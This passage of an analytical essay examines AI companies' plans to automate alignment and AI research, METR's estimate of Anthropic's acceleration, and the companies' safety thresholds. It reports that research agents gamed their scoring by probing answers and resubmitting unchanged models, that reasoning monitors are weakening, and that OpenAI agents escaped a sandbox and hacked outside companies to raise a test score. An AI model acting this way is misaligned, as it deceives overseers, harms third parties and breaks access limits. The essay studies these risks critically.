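OpenAI publicly promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had at the time. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and folded it into its broader research, as Fortune (2024) reported that month. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI never provided the 20% and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

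If they are right, OpenAI never gave the plan the promised resources, so we can't conclude much about whether it would have worked. But the episode is a good reason to doubt a company that says it will use automated research for safety, since it can always use the same chips for something more profitable. The team's four years would have ended in July 2027, eight months before OpenAI's current target date for an automated AI researcher. The purpose has also broadened from alignment in the 2023 plan to "deep learning and alignment" in the 2028 one.

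### What automated researchers have managed

Leike later worked on Wen and colleagues' experiment at Anthropic, which is the best-known evidence for (3). In it, agents closed 97% of the gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers, while two researchers closed 23%. The supervisor was a small model standing in for people, and it supervised a larger model standing in for superintelligence. The larger model was trained on the small model's judgments of which of two chat replies was better, many of which were wrong. If the small model were right 60% of the time and a strong model trained on correct answers 80% of the time, closing 23% of the gap would mean being right 64.6% of the time, and closing 97% would mean 79.4%.

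The two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' result is impressive, but they used 800 hours in total, whereas the two researchers had about 112 if they worked eight hours a day. The agents could also submit as many answers as they liked and see each score, so the test gradually became a practice set.

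The agents' best method also closed 94% of the gap on mathematics, but only 47% on code. Their second-best closed 75% on mathematics but made performance on code worse. When the researchers tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic trains its products with, performance improved by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had closed 78% of the gap. The researchers tried it in only one simple way, so the failure isn't strong evidence that such methods can't transfer.

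Anthropic says it chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation", because a single number measured success. Even so, the agents found ways to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the larger model to choose that answer. Others worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the cheating they found, but they hadn't predicted any of it.

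In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a broader job. They chose ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), and had five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on each. An agent would propose a training method, try it on a small model for about half an hour and get a score. The score combined several tests, and a method had to improve results on every test to score above zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

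For all ten faults, the top method improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large, and the methods mostly reduced the faults in longer conversations designed to provoke them. This is better evidence than a high score on the original tests, which might only mean the agents had learned to pass them.

The study's comparison with people is much weaker. Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in AI safety and a paper on one of the faults, for ideas on seven of them. The researchers submitted 30 ideas, with up to eight hours for each. They never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average, but it was the best of about 150 attempts, and the agents saw their score after each one. Chen and colleagues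 don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people should choose the tests and refine the most promising methods, while agents search for them. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people earned $150.

A smaller trial was closer to what the companies want to do. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet was trying to raise the score on that same audit, and it was nearly as capable as the model it was training, so the trial provides little evidence about aligning a far more capable successor.

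Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would survive long training on other tasks. That could matter a great deal since, according to Pachocki, a model that generally thinks "aligned" thoughts can learn to bend them if it then trains hard enough on very difficult goals.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions without a score to work toward. In this test, which Salvaggio cites, researchers graded agents' attempts at the questions behind their own unpublished papers, two of which had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each paper, an agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models and further credit for experiments.

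The graders rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the original researchers', but they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. None of these reviews recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

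Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the marks were low enough that bias probably doesn't explain them, and a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way on one of the questions.

Kirgis and colleagues' main agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did so well for Chen and colleagues, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the tasks than with the model. When the agents have a score to raise, they can try hundreds of ideas with little effort and keep whatever raises it. Without a score, they have to judge for themselves whether their work is good, and so far they do this badly.

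### Checking work that people couldn't do

Alignment research often has no trustworthy way to score results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that automating this research could therefore convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone.

Nobody can safely test a superintelligent system by giving it the chance to do great harm, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about the real system. Human judgement on such questions may be wrong in consistent ways. If people train AI researchers by rewarding work that looks right to them, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people don't notice. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In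 one of Bowkis and colleagues' examples, an agent gives a test for scheming a file name that includes the word "scheming", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Somebody also has to combine the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all would miss the model if it were false, the chance is at least 5%. Copies of one AI system are especially likely to share assumptions because they share their training.

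Other sciences recover from this sort of mistake because later experiments correct it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. Experiments and a better theory later led physicists to give up the idea, and nobody was hurt in the meantime. With alignment, people might discover the mistake only after releasing a misaligned system.

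The usual reply is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Anyone who knows the rules can check a finished sudoku, even if they couldn't have solved it. Wen and colleagues say they spent "far less time" understanding and verifying their agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with them. This reply works when a right answer is easy to recognise. A reviewer can quickly confirm that a method lowers a model's score on a deception test, but will find it far harder to confirm that the model has become more honest and hasn't just learned to pass the test. Wen and colleagues expect some future ideas to be hard to verify if people reward AI researchers only for results.

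People might split a difficult judgement into parts that are easier to check, or have two AI systems argue about it while a person looks for the flaw. Bowkis and colleagues think these methods are worth developing, but say that some of the parts would still be difficult to judge, and that existing versions lack a satisfactory way to combine the parts when their uncertainties are related, as in the example of the ten studies.

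People can also check the AI researcher, rather than its research, by reading its written reasoning, as OpenAI does. OpenAI rewards its models for good results and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide its motives there. Reading the reasoning is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating it or managing without it. Pachocki says that models also now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of these interactions, which makes it harder to avoid rewarding or punishing the reasoning as well.

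This weakens one of the main safeguards on automated alignment research. Chen and colleagues used the agents' written reasoning to help catch cheating, which they found in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. One agent wrote that this was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. An agent that planned the same trick without writing it down would be harder to catch.

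Pachocki hopes to make the reasoning easier to monitor again, and to build monitors that also examine the network's internal workings. Until that succeeds, he expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how much confidence people have in monitoring. A less careful company could carry on without that confidence, so the limit would be reassuring only if every company respected it.

### Whether safety or capability gains more

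A system that can do alignment research can probably also make AI more capable, so it matters how much it speeds up each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at the present pace alignment needs six more years of work, and that in four years capability research will produce a system that is dangerous without it:

| Alignment research | Capability research | Alignment is ready in | The dangerous system is ready in | Alignment arrives |
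|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faster | No faster | 6 years | 4 years | 2 years late |
| 4x faster | 4x faster | 18 months | 12 months | 6 months late |
| 2x faster | 4x faster | 3 years | 1 year | 2 years late |
| 8x faster | 4x faster | 9 months | 12 months | 3 months early |

Here, alignment finishes first only if automation speeds it up more than 1.5 times as much as it speeds up capability research. An equal speed-up helps only if the company is willing to wait, in which case it would have to hold the dangerous system back for six months instead of two years.

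Automated research may advance capability more than safety. Developers can usually measure whether a model has become better at a task, change the training and measure again. Pachocki says that current methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones. He also admits that progress in alignment "may not sufficiently outstrip" progress in general intelligence, and OpenAI says it "cannot assume" that alignment and safety will keep pace. Chen and colleagues worry that although their agents could test a method in half an hour, some faults might appear only when a model has been working for days, and each attempt to fix those would take much longer.

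But capability research needs judgement too. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues found, such as sticking with a hopeless approach, would hold back an agent looking for a new way to train models just as much as one working on alignment. If agents' judgement stays poor, neither kind of research will speed up as much as the companies hope. Faults that people can already measure, such as Chen and colleagues' ten, might be among the first problems that automated research helps with.

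A company could also shift the balance toward alignment by assigning most of its agents to it. Pachocki wants something like this, since he says OpenAI must focus its increasingly automated research on new insights into alignment and monitoring. But if two of the six years of alignment work in the example required human judgement that AI can't speed up, alignment would take at least two years however many agents worked on it. The company would then gain more by slowing its capability research than by adding still more agents to alignment.

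Governments or companies could instead limit automated research but exempt safety work, as Anthropic's waiting rule for new models does. But it is hard to decide what counts as safety work. Pachocki says that OpenAI's progress on alignment has been "very intertwined with general AI progress". One of his examples is training models on people's ratings of their answers, which was also key to making the first AI assistants. A broad exemption could let a company continue much of its ordinary research by calling it alignment. A narrower one might cover tests for deception or attempts to break a monitoring system, which seem less likely to make the next model more capable.

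None of the three studies measures how much the same agents would speed up comparable capability work, so we can't tell from them whether alignment or capability research gains more. A better experiment would give the same agents equal budgets for both kinds of research and compare their progress with that of people working without AI. The alignment problems would have to include some without a ready-made score. For these, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that people finished after the agents' training cutoff, so that the researchers have answers the agents haven't seen.

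It would also help to know whether reviewers can keep up with better agents. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, also with AI help, tries to find them. If reviewers kept finding nearly all the errors as the agents improved, there would be much less reason to worry about undetected mistakes. If they found fewer with each new model, more automated alignment research might make people more confident without making anyone safer.

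The companies could provide further evidence by showing that methods discovered by agents work on frontier models, survive later training and reduce faults that nobody had thought to test for at the time. They could also publish how much of their agents' time and computing power goes to safety, which outsiders have good reason to ask about after Superalignment. OpenAI's figures divide its agents' work into phases, such as building and analysing, but not into safety and capability.

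### AI as a defence against AI

Pachocki's "strongest argument" for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against dangers from AI. He says that AI is becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems, and that agents will be able to reach all but the most secure infrastructure. Someone could train an agent to do harm, and it might go well beyond what its operator wanted. Other agents could pursue their own goals by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing people. AI might also help people engineer pathogens. Pachocki wants powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents as they act and invent new kinds of protection.

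This argument assumes less than the alignment argument in one respect. A model can find flaws in software even if nobody has solved alignment for superintelligence, and an engineer can often check whether a flaw is real. If defenders get a model six months before attackers have anything as good, they can use that time to fix weaknesses the attackers would have found.

But defenders have to fix the flaws they find. When Anthropic gave defenders Mythos Preview, it found serious flaws faster than people could patch them. A smarter model would presumably find even more and might write better patches, but somebody would still need to test and install the patches. Pachocki says we have a narrow window to tighten security with "the best available models". That is a reason to get today's models to the people who run critical systems as soon as possible, but a much weaker reason to train the next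 models quickly.

The argument also doesn't justify going as fast as possible. Defenders need to stay ahead of the systems that attackers are likely to have. Those systems depend partly on what the leading companies build, since others can copy or steal it, and a model used for defense today may be used by attackers next year. If the leading companies all slowed down together, attackers would probably improve more slowly too, and defenders would need less new capability to stay ahead of them.

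A company also can't assume that the dangerous AI will be someone else's. In the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into another company's systems. Pachocki says that the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but clearly ignored the limits of their task in other ways. A system that defends a power grid may need extensive access to it, and the more access a system has, the more trustworthy it has to be.

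The defence argument therefore depends on progress in alignment. If a company trains smarter models faster than it can align them, it won't be able to trust them as defenders, and the models may themselves threaten other people.

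## Whether the companies' own warning thresholds have been reached

A company that can't yet trust its models as defenders can still promise to notice the danger in time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy that lists the capabilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. All three include thresholds for AI that does AI research. If the thresholds are set at the right level, and reaching one has real consequences, it may be reasonable to keep building automated researchers until a model reaches one.

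### What each threshold triggers

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model is "High" if using it is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how they worked in 2024. At this level, OpenAI must meet a set standard of security. A model is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. Signs of this would be an agent that surpasses human research scientists, or a generational improvement, such as from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace lasting several months. At this level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

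The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets separate levels for acceleration and automation. Google reaches the first level if its use of a model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the second if a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Both levels call for tighter security and a safety case, a written argument that the risks are acceptable.

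The threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) splits this into two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is AI's automation of the research rather than more computing power or some other input. By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

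| Threshold | Speed of progress it names | What the company must or plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | None | Meet a security standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | 5x the 2024 pace for several months, or a superhuman research agent | Halt until it has specified safeguards |
| Google, acceleration | "Substantially" above the historical pace | Tighten security, write a safety case |
| Google, automation | None | Tighten security further, write a safety case |
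| Anthropic | 2x the fastest earlier pace | Tighten security, monitor internal development |

Only OpenAI's Critical level requires a halt, and its speed test is very hard to meet. If "several months" means three, a company moving at five times the old pace would make what used to be fifteen months of progress before it met the test. Anthropic's threshold applies much sooner but requires less of the company, and serves more to warn of danger than to contain it.

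OpenAI's High level sounds a lot like the automated research intern that OpenAI announced in September 2026. An assistant that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days is roughly equivalent to a good research engineer working for a senior colleague. OpenAI could therefore hardly reach its March 2028 goal without first passing High. The April 2025 rules let it continue past that level as long as its security is good enough.

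### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders know most about Anthropic's position because Anthropic let METR examine it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers work done from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. They held around fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

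Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, headcount, staff surveys, spending on AI agents, and records of how much more efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive. METR worked from records and conversations, and didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

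METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines many benchmarks into one score, so that people can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even though the older tests have become too easy. METR found that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On this measure, Anthropic made about two years of its earlier progress in one year.

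The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. These models make a lasting change in Anthropic's pace more plausible, whereas the public models alone could suggest one big jump with Mythos and then a return to the old pace. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7x in the technical document for its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the unreleased models.

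The confidence interval makes the result look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on METR's assumptions about how hard the test questions are. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

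METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration today, but thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Others said they used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now, as one put it, people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Anthropic's own staff disagree about how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

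METR also looked for bottlenecks that might prevent further progress over the next twelve months, such as a shortage of data, computing power or ideas for better algorithms. It saw no evidence of significant ones, but its view changed several times as it learned more, and it says it isn't confident in this conclusion.

### What Anthropic held back

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

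Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive. He also argued that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worry METR. He thinks Anthropic made the right decision, though it is still weighing the drawbacks.

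This is a good defence of keeping a new training method secret. If Anthropic has found a way to halve the computing power a training run needs, the public is probably safer if it stays secret. It is a weaker defence of hiding how much progress came from algorithms and how much from people, since a rival would learn little from a percentage. Outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions hid each kind of information.

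The defence also doesn't explain why a second team shouldn't see the evidence in confidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should want to read the full report. METR had no financial interest in its findings, but one member of its team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Both problems would be less serious if someone else read the same documents.

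Anthropic also dropped a check that would have helped judge its case for automated safety research. METR had planned to examine how the company divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic withdrew this part midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

METR's conclusion still has some value despite the redactions. Anthropic let METR publish a figure higher than Anthropic's own latest one, and a statement that Anthropic may already have crossed its threshold. A company that wanted to use redactions to look good would have removed those first. But Anthropic was approaching a share offering, and investors may not have seen fast progress as bad.

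### How much faster researchers would have to work

Anthropic's staff, voting with emoji in informal Slack polls, said that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, roughly double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats this as very weak evidence, and even if individual employees really were twelve times as productive, the company as a whole would speed up much less.

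People can do far more work without producing much more of value. In a METR (2026) survey on the effects of AI tools, participants reported a median speedup of 3x but only a 1.4x to 2x change in the value of their work. They may use much of the extra speed on tasks that weren't worth doing before. METR also gives tentative reasons to think these self-reports were too high.

Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculates from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge each day that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. He gets this result with several standard economic models, but all of them assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. He says that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

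In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research doubted the claim that Mythos had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. Taken literally, the claim means that Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI if everyone there could think, write and hold meetings four times as fast, which Redwood Research thought very unlikely.

Amdahl's law shows why a large gain on most tasks can be a much smaller gain overall. Suppose AI makes 80% of a researcher's work ten times as fast and doesn't affect the rest. (This is a different 80% from METR's guess about the cause of the acceleration.) Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 8 hours for the faster part and 20 for the rest:

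100 / (8 + 20) ≈ 3.6

So the researcher is about 3.6 times as fast, not ten times.

Cotra asks how much faster researchers would have to be for a company's overall progress to double. Her argument has three steps.

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If each used to contribute half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must supply three times as much as before to double the total. If compute used to contribute only a third, they must supply 2.5 times as much. Cotra gives about the same range, then widens it to between 2x and 3x, partly because AI may not be responsible for the whole speed-up.
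2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then in a simple economic model the output grows with the square root of labour. Going two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace after several months, researchers need still more help, so Cotra guesses that the gain must now be around 10x.

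She calls this very uncertain but notes that it matches the 12x in the staff polls surprisingly well.

The same argument also works in reverse. If researchers are 3.6 times as fast, as in the Amdahl example, algorithms improve about 1.9 times as fast (roughly the square root of 3.6). Overall progress is then only about 1.4 times as fast if compute used to contribute half of it, and 1.6 times if compute used to contribute a third. A company could make four fifths of its research work ten times as fast and still be well short of doubling its overall rate of progress, even before it started to run out of easy ideas.

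This is in some tension with METR's findings. By Amdahl's law, a 10x gain would require AI to speed up more than 90% of researchers' work, no matter how fast it did that work. But Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and makes few fully autonomous contributions. Perhaps it does assist them with nearly everything, including deciding what to try. Cotra's model may instead be too simple, because AI might also help people get more out of the same experiments. Or Anthropic's overall progress may not have quite doubled.

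### Reasons to doubt the doubling

The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Rodriguez cites, favours the last of these explanations. Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he puts Anthropic's progress since October 2025 at only about 1.4 times its earlier pace. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores are just the main part Anthropic didn't redact. He may well be right, but sceptics would have to accept a conclusion based on evidence they can't see.

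METR also gets 1.4x when it includes models from every developer. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is catching up, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do, in which case the comparison understates its progress. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, examined this with public data and expected to undermine METR's result, but Rodriguez reports that he was convinced by it.

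Another doubt is that AECI measures work that is easy to grade. A model can be good at such work and still be bad at research, as with the agents that failed to turn open-ended research questions into acceptable papers. Anthropic's models are also starting to get nearly everything right on many of the tests, which makes further progress harder to measure.

Growth in the index could also understate growth in real-world effects, as METR says it sometimes has. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where AI's test scores haven't been rising much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

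METR's report changed some experts' minds. Mowshowitz says that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. According to Rodriguez, Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong. Mowshowitz changed his own view only slightly, because the companies had been saying much the same for months. The report persuaded people like Greenblatt, which is some evidence that it is good, but they read the same redacted version as everyone else.

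A separate dispute is whether the acceleration will build on itself. Cotra says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The main reason for doubt is in her own third step: ideas get harder to find. If AI's help stopped growing today, researchers would gradually run out of easy ideas and progress would fall back towards its old pace, even though they were still working ten times as fast. Progress keeps accelerating only if each new model speeds up research by more than the harder problems slow it down.

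Test scores from a single year can't settle whether the companies' warning thresholds have been reached. The reported gains at Anthropic doubled within months, which would suggest a strong feedback loop if the polls behind them were reliable. Anthropic's estimates of how much research effort each new improvement takes would be better evidence, but its redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress.

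### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

In May 2026, before the assessment, METR criticised the part of Anthropic's February risk report that said Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. The survey had a small sample and badly framed questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

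METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see. So the same problem of trust existed months before the November redactions.

In its August report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

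METR is right about this. "Less than two" was a fair summary of Anthropic's best guess, but a reader would naturally take it to mean that the threshold was some way off.

The published estimates then rose. In September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5x or more in its system card (the document that describes a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 5.5, and at 1.7x in the one for Haiku 5.5. In early November, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

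On 5 November, alongside its assessment, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The next day, Cotra said that, from her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, it looks as if Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

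Part of this disagreement is about whether the 2x threshold counts all acceleration or only the acceleration that AI causes. Suppose Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI caused 80% of the increase. AI alone then accounts for a speed-up of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72x. Anthropic has almost reached the threshold if it counts total acceleration. If it counts only AI's contribution, total progress would have to reach 2.25x, assuming AI still caused 80% of the increase.

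Cotra's summary supports counting the total, since the first condition is about overall progress and the second requires only that AI be plausibly responsible. But someone could read the second condition as requiring AI to be responsible for the whole doubling. Anthropic could clarify which reading it intends.

The result also depends on the baseline. The policy compares present progress with the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, while METR compares it with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR says that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the fastest sustained rate had been 20% higher than METR's baseline, METR's 1.9x would become about 1.6x under the policy. But the policy also counts what Anthropic expects, so the company could cross the threshold before its measured progress had doubled.

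The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure is about as likely to be above 2 as below it. An estimate of 1.97 is therefore not a good reason to proceed as if the threshold hasn't been reached.

A cautious company would require good evidence that it is below the threshold. On METR's figures, Anthropic can't show this. A looser rule, requiring action only on good evidence that the company is above the threshold, wouldn't have been triggered. Much of the disagreement between "less than two" in August and "already crossed" in November is about who has the burden of proof.

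McCandlish promised in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its policy. Anthropic disclosed its position in the filing before publishing that analysis. According to Rodriguez, who still describes the August report as Anthropic's last public one, Anthropic says in the latest version of the filing that it has now crossed its threshold, because of both its current speed and what it expects from its next models. It gives no plan for next steps and says only that it is evaluating the implications.

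### Whether a company can be its own referee

An AI company that is trying to automate its research wants the capability that its warning threshold measures, so crossing the threshold shows that the work is going well. This is unusual, because a threshold usually marks something that the person it binds would rather avoid. A driver who wants another drink, for example, doesn't want to be over the alcohol limit.

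This gives the company a reason to tell investors and recruits that AI is transforming its research, and a reason to describe the same progress more modestly under its safety policy. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that it hadn't yet reached 2x. The next month it reported that AI had completed about a quarter of its August research with only high-level supervision. Both statements may be true, since the first is about how fast the company progresses and the second is about who does the work. But outsiders should compare what a company says in its safety reports with what it says elsewhere.

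Anthropic eventually reported a conclusion that was inconvenient for it. Within a few months, it went from saying it had "not yet" crossed the threshold to saying it "may imminently" cross it, and then to saying it had. We can't tell how much of this was due to METR, because the estimates were rising anyway and investors can sue over a misleading filing. Still, Anthropic had invited METR in and given it more than METR expected, when it would have been easier to do neither.

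The delay matters more when progress is fast. METR's review appeared nearly four months after the date of the models it covered. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it previously made in more than seven months. Some delay is unavoidable, because nobody can measure a change in pace without several data points from after the change. A threshold based on measured acceleration will therefore tend to be triggered late, which is a good reason for Anthropic to include expected acceleration in the test. But forecasts are easier to dispute than measurements, so this part of the test depends even more on who judges it.

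Evaluators with permanent access might shorten the delay. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received office space, company hardware and access to internal tools in October. They may publish assessments without Anthropic's prior approval, subject to limited redactions, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. These terms are better than those for METR's November assessment, which let Anthropic remove anything that wasn't public. McCandlish says the two arrangements are separate.

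METR still can't make Anthropic do anything. Donors pay for its work, which protects it from financial pressure from Anthropic, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains. But METR is at Anthropic by invitation, which the company could withdraw. Even an honest evaluator would have to think about that before reporting something unfavorable.

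Even a fully independent judge wouldn't help much if crossing the threshold had few consequences. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in February 2026, so crossing its threshold now mainly requires better security and monitoring. These measures are useful because a stolen model could speed up a less careful developer, but they don't slow the research the threshold covers. Anthropic may also be unable to provide them in time. Rodriguez interprets the policy as requiring security that can stop the world's best-resourced hackers, which RAND considers impossible for now.

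The defence would be much stronger if a company said in advance exactly what it would stop doing at each threshold, and let someone else decide when it had reached one. OpenAI's Critical level meets the first condition because it requires a halt. But under the April 2025 rules, OpenAI's own leaders make the final decision on whether a model has reached that level, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight from a board committee. They would be deciding whether to halt a project they had spent years trying to complete, probably just as it started to work.

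## Pauses, waiting periods and other limits on speed

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026, though neither cited a threshold for automated research as the reason. OpenAI stopped some training after its agents broke into other companies' systems. Anthropic postponed training its next model and decided to wait two weeks before using new models to improve later ones. A company that gives up speed is sacrificing something for its stated beliefs, so these steps could partly answer the charge of inconsistency, but how far they do depends heavily on what each company actually slowed.

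### What OpenAI stopped

On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that runs the sealed-off environments where its models train, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

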